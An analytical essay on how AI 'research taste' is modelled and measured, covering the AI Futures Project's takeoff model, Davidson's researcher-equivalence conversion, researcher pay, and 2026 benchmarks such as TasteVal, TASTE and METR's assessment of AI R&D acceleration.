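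In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's research taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute. Better taste leads to better software, which raises effective compute and improves taste again. But improvements become harder to find as software gets better. Suppose each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, and each doubling of software efficiency requires β more doublings of research effort to keep up the same pace. If m is greater than β, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, even without more computers or programmers. The project calls this a taste-only singularity. It occurred in 38% of simulations using parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders.

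The simulation also uses the human range to define superintelligence. A superintelligent AI must be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the typical professional, in nearly every kind of intellectual work. If the best person is 3 SD above the median, superintelligence begins at 9 SD. Under this definition, a wider human range makes superintelligence harder to reach.

The original model averages taste across the company, so the top 0.3% of researchers supply only about 1% of the total. One reader objected that these researchers must matter more, because they set the direction for everyone else. The builders agreed that another way of combining researchers might be better, but said they had run out of time to add one. The model therefore in effect treats progress as the work of many people, though its builders had not set out to take that position.

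### Davidson's conversion into extra researchers

Tom Davidson converts improvements in researchers' quality into equivalent increases in their number. In his example, making existing researchers one standard deviation better would speed up progress as much as having three times as many of the same quality, which would make progress 1.5 times as fast. He then applies the same conversion to every further standard deviation.

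| Improvement in ability | Equivalent number of researchers | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 3 times as many | 1.5 times |
| 3 SD | 27 times as many | 3.4 times |
| 9 SD | About 20,000 times as many | 38 times |

Davidson uses the number of researchers only as a unit of measurement. He does not believe that 20,000 ordinary researchers could do the work of one extraordinary one, and he thinks a supergenius might make discoveries that no number of average people would ever make. His method overstates what real crowds can do, but he hopes this error roughly cancels when the added researchers represent better judgement. The crucial assumption is that the ninth standard deviation of ability speeds up progress by as much as the first.

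He also made two estimates of how much a tenfold rise in effective compute would speed up progress if it went into making researchers better. His own median parameters gave a factor of 4. Combining a survey of AI company researchers with Greenblatt's estimates gave 2.2, and he concluded that he might have been giving better judgement too much weight. The difference would compound if both factors held for six tenfold rises, making progress about 4,100 times as fast on the first estimate and about 110 times as fast on the second.

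Returns to ability may also be greater above the human range than within it. A human scientist who is slightly better than her rivals mostly makes discoveries that one of them would soon have made, as Merton's lists suggest. An AI with no equals would find a large stock of ideas that were easy for it but that nobody had been able to reach. Davidson thought this plausible and suggested checking whether the gap between the tenth-best researcher and the best is unusually large for the difference in rank. That would be the right comparison, but it depends on the few people whose records luck and fame distort most.

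### Three curves that agree about people

To see how much depends on the shape of the curve, suppose that a researcher 3 SD above the median (rounded from the AI Futures Project's 3.1) is 3.7 times as good as the median researcher. If gains multiply, each further 3 SD multiplies the result by 3.7. If they add, each further 3 SD adds 2.7 times the median. If they level off, each further 3 SD adds half as much as the 3 SD before it.

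| SD above the median | Gains multiply | Gains add | Gains level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 14 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 51 | 9.1 | 5.7 |

The three curves differ by at most about 40% between the median and the best human, but by a factor of nine at 9 SD, where superintelligence begins by the AI Futures Project's definition. An AI at that level would be 51 times as good as the median researcher on one curve, but only about one and a half times as good as the best human on another.

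To tell the curves apart, we would need to know whether someone 1 SD above the median is 1.5 or 2.1 times as good as the median researcher. Even the records of the physicists Sinatra and colleagues studied are too noisy to settle this for any individual. After 20 papers, luck would still typically throw off an estimate of a physicist's Q by about 24%. Averaging over many scientists reduces this error but doesn't remove the influence of fame or well-equipped laboratories.

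If the straight line continued below the median, about 13% of researchers would have negative taste, so gains cannot be additive across the whole range of researchers. Gains that multiply never make taste negative. But the curve could still bend somewhere above the median, and the forecasts depend on its shape beyond the best human.

The AI Futures Project's main evidence on the shape is a survey of 12 people. The project used the answers to compare the rise in taste per SD from the 90th percentile to the top with the rise per SD from the median to the top. If gains multiply, the ratio of the first to the second should be 1. The median answer was 1.01 if respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. If one compares the factors by which taste rises, a straight line through the same 3.7 would give a ratio of about 0.9 for 1,000 researchers and a little over 0.8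 for 100. The answers therefore lean towards multiplying, but the impressions of 12 people are weak evidence for such a small difference.

One reader of the model said they had no idea whether someone 9 standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times as good. The model's builders replied that multiplying is a good approximation around the human range and that the model slows the gains at higher levels. They also acknowledge that many of the model's other parameters are intuitive guesses.

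In AI research, the best people seem much better than the median researcher at getting results from a given amount of computing power. Greenblatt takes this as a reason to doubt that the gains from greater ability level off immediately above the human range, since they are still large at the top of it. But he accepts that they might shrink sharply just beyond that range, as they must wherever the task limits how well anyone can do.

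### What researchers' pay reveals

Some people cite salaries as evidence that researchers differ by far more than a factor of 3.7. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the most sought-after researchers at leading AI companies earn more than $30 million a year. Most of their colleagues earn around $1 million, and an average postdoctoral researcher in AI earns less than a hundredth as much as the stars. If pay were proportional to quality, an AI that matched a star would be worth more than a hundred that matched a postdoc.

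Epoch AI argues that one AI researcher can earn 100 times as much as another without being nearly 100 times better, because AI research meets the two conditions for Rosen's superstar effect. A single improvement to a model reaches almost a billion users, and several good researchers can't easily replace an excellent one.

Researchers' pay can differ much more than their ability. Suppose a very good researcher produces two valuable insights a year, a star produces three, and each insight is worth $30 million to the company. The star is then worth $30 million a year more than the very good researcher, so the company could rationally pay the star 30 times as much as a colleague on $1 million, even though the star is only one and a half times as good.

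Other things also raise pay. Star researchers know the results of expensive experiments that their next employer would otherwise have to repeat. Many also manage teams. Companies that believe they are racing for an enormous prize may pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning, and they could be wrong about how much a star adds. In Shockley's laboratories, by contrast, pay varied much less than output. Pay is therefore a poor measure of quality, and can overstate or understate the differences between researchers.

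This objection barely weakens the forecasts above, since none of them assumes a quality gap of 100 to 1. It matters more for the popular idea of the "10x researcher". It also raises the question of whether a company with millions of good AI researchers would gain much from having better ones, and all three forecasts depend on the answer.

### When copies can replace better researchers

Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of the ten, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they would choose much the same experiments and get the same two insights. With the number of experiments fixed, the laboratory can learn more only through better judgement.

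More copies of an AI help when ideas are easy to test. Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance of noticing the trick that solves a problem. If 60 such researchers work independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one notices it. In mathematics, a proof checker can then pick out the correct solution from the 60 attempts. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments would have to choose which ten of the 60 suggestions to test, which again takes research taste.

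The calculation also assumes that the 60 researchers think independently, as people with different training do to some extent. Copies of one AI share knowledge and habits, so the sixtieth copy may add very little, although companies could vary the copies' instructions or use several AI systems. Adding copies won't help if none of them has any chance of noticing the trick.

The AI Futures Model includes some of these limits. By default, having 100 times as many AI programmers helps only as much as making the existing ones ten times as fast. Another parameter sets how much faster research would go with unlimited programming but no additional computers for experiments, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times. At the low end, more copies would soon add almost nothing, and further progress would depend on taste. At the high end, a company could make a lot of progress with AI researchers no better than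 its present staff.

Longer thinking can partly make up for an AI model's lower quality. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made the model Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments. It began to predict results in numbers and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment. It appeared to need about a quarter less computing time for the same results, although the margin of error included no improvement. With the extra thinking, it performed about as well as its successor, Opus 5.5, at a 42% higher total cost. More work and better work are therefore less distinct for AI than for people, since a company can use computing power to get either.

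### Measuring research taste directly

Forecasters had to rely on surveys because nobody had measured research taste on its own. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure it by separating the choice of experiments from their execution. They set eight problems in AI research, in areas such as selecting training data. A human or an AI proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for every participant. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor.

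The researchers recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. By their definition, a participant who matches that attempt's score in half the computing time has twice the taste of the expert who made it. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

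We can roughly compare this with the 3.7 above. There were about three experts per problem, and the best of three people is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the typical one. If experts differ as much as the AI Futures Project assumes, that best expert has 1.4 times the typical expert's taste, and Opus 5.5 has about 3.3 times the typical expert's. Opus 5.5 would then already be close to the best human researchers at this kind of work. The margin of error is wide, and the experts may not resemble the staff of a leading AI company.

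How fast AI is improving depends on the measure. Measured by computing time saved, the best AI systems' taste has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, a 16-fold increase per year. Measured by the quality of the final result, it has doubled every 14.6 months, less than a twofold increase per year, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates can differ this much because results improve slowly towards the end of a long series of experiments, so an AI that is only a little better than the expert can reach the expert's final score much sooner. AI's lead over the best human will therefore look much larger in computing time saved than in quality of results.

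Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, using project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters. This raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They stress that this is an extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the parts of taste they did not measure, above all choosing which problems are worth solving, improve equally fast.

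Their problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which researchers at the frontier seldom have. When they hid the scoring method for four of the problems, Opus 5.0's taste fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The experts had been able to see their scores and were not retested under the harder conditions. The best human participants were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. They measured how much results varied between identical runs, while one of the strongest AI systems, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment.

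None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. So this result doesn't show that AI still lacks the creativity of the best people. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. Both people and AI had 40 hours of computing time and a score to maximise, which gave them little reason to invent anything.

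### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI systems judge research proposals, a skill that gets no quick feedback. An AI wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them. AI systems then had to pick the better proposal in 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the reference answers, which were based on those scores, an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI system, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others did no better than guessing.

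Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal from a pair only 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Agreement rose to 68% when they had discussed the proposals in pairs and felt strongly confident. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, including many in which the two proposals answered different questions.

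The 77% therefore describes the comparisons on which experts agree most. On typical pairs, the experts had no consensus for an AI to match. The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded. An AI with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong, so the test could never show AI exceeding the best humans. But superior judgement is unlikely to explain scores near 50%, since an AI with excellent judgement should still agree with experts on the clearest cases.

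Poor judgement of research may not fully explain the low scores. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that AI systems gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, so better instructions or training might close part of the gap quickly.

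Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance on this task. With only 92 pairs, a system that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between these systems mean little. But both scored far below the experts' 77%, so doing well at other tasks is evidently not enough to do well at this one.

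These results make it doubtful that all parts of research taste improve at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured. An AI can outperform experts at finding the next experiment when each result is scored, and still be worse than they are at deciding which project deserves a year's work. A single number for research taste, such as 3.3 times the typical expert or 9 SD above the median, would not show that difference.

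### AI's effect on AI research in November 2026

METR has looked for the same unevenness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR had the models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

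Despite these weaknesses, AI seems to be speeding up AI research considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret that evidence.

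Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They now expect an AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

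This acceleration does not show that AI has better judgement than researchers. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, AI's research taste in September 2026 was typically about equal to the median researcher's. Many fast AI programmers with ordinary taste could therefore account for the speed-up. This supports the view that copies can partly replace quality, and the lack of a visible bottleneck suggests that they have not yet reached the limit in Epoch AI's laboratory. But a doubling of speed is far smaller than the factors of 100 or more that the forecasts reach after six tenfold rises, and copies may help much less by then.

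Uneven ability across tasks affects these forecasts more than it would affect a comparison of two people. People who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others, so a single position on a scale describes them fairly well. AI systems are less consistent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two that lead its index of general AI capability. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

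Greenblatt's reply is that an AI can often reach a goal by another route, so a weakness in one area need not hold it back. This works only where another route exists. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of a research project 100 times as fast as people, who still have to do the remaining 10% at their usual pace. The project then takes

0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109

of the original time, which makes it about nine times as fast. Making the AI 10,000 times as fast at the same 90% would raise this only to ten times. If the AI instead learned to do 99% of the work at its original speed, the project would go 50 times as fast. Until AI can do nearly every part of research, progress therefore depends more on its weakest skills than on how far it exceeds the best humans at the others.
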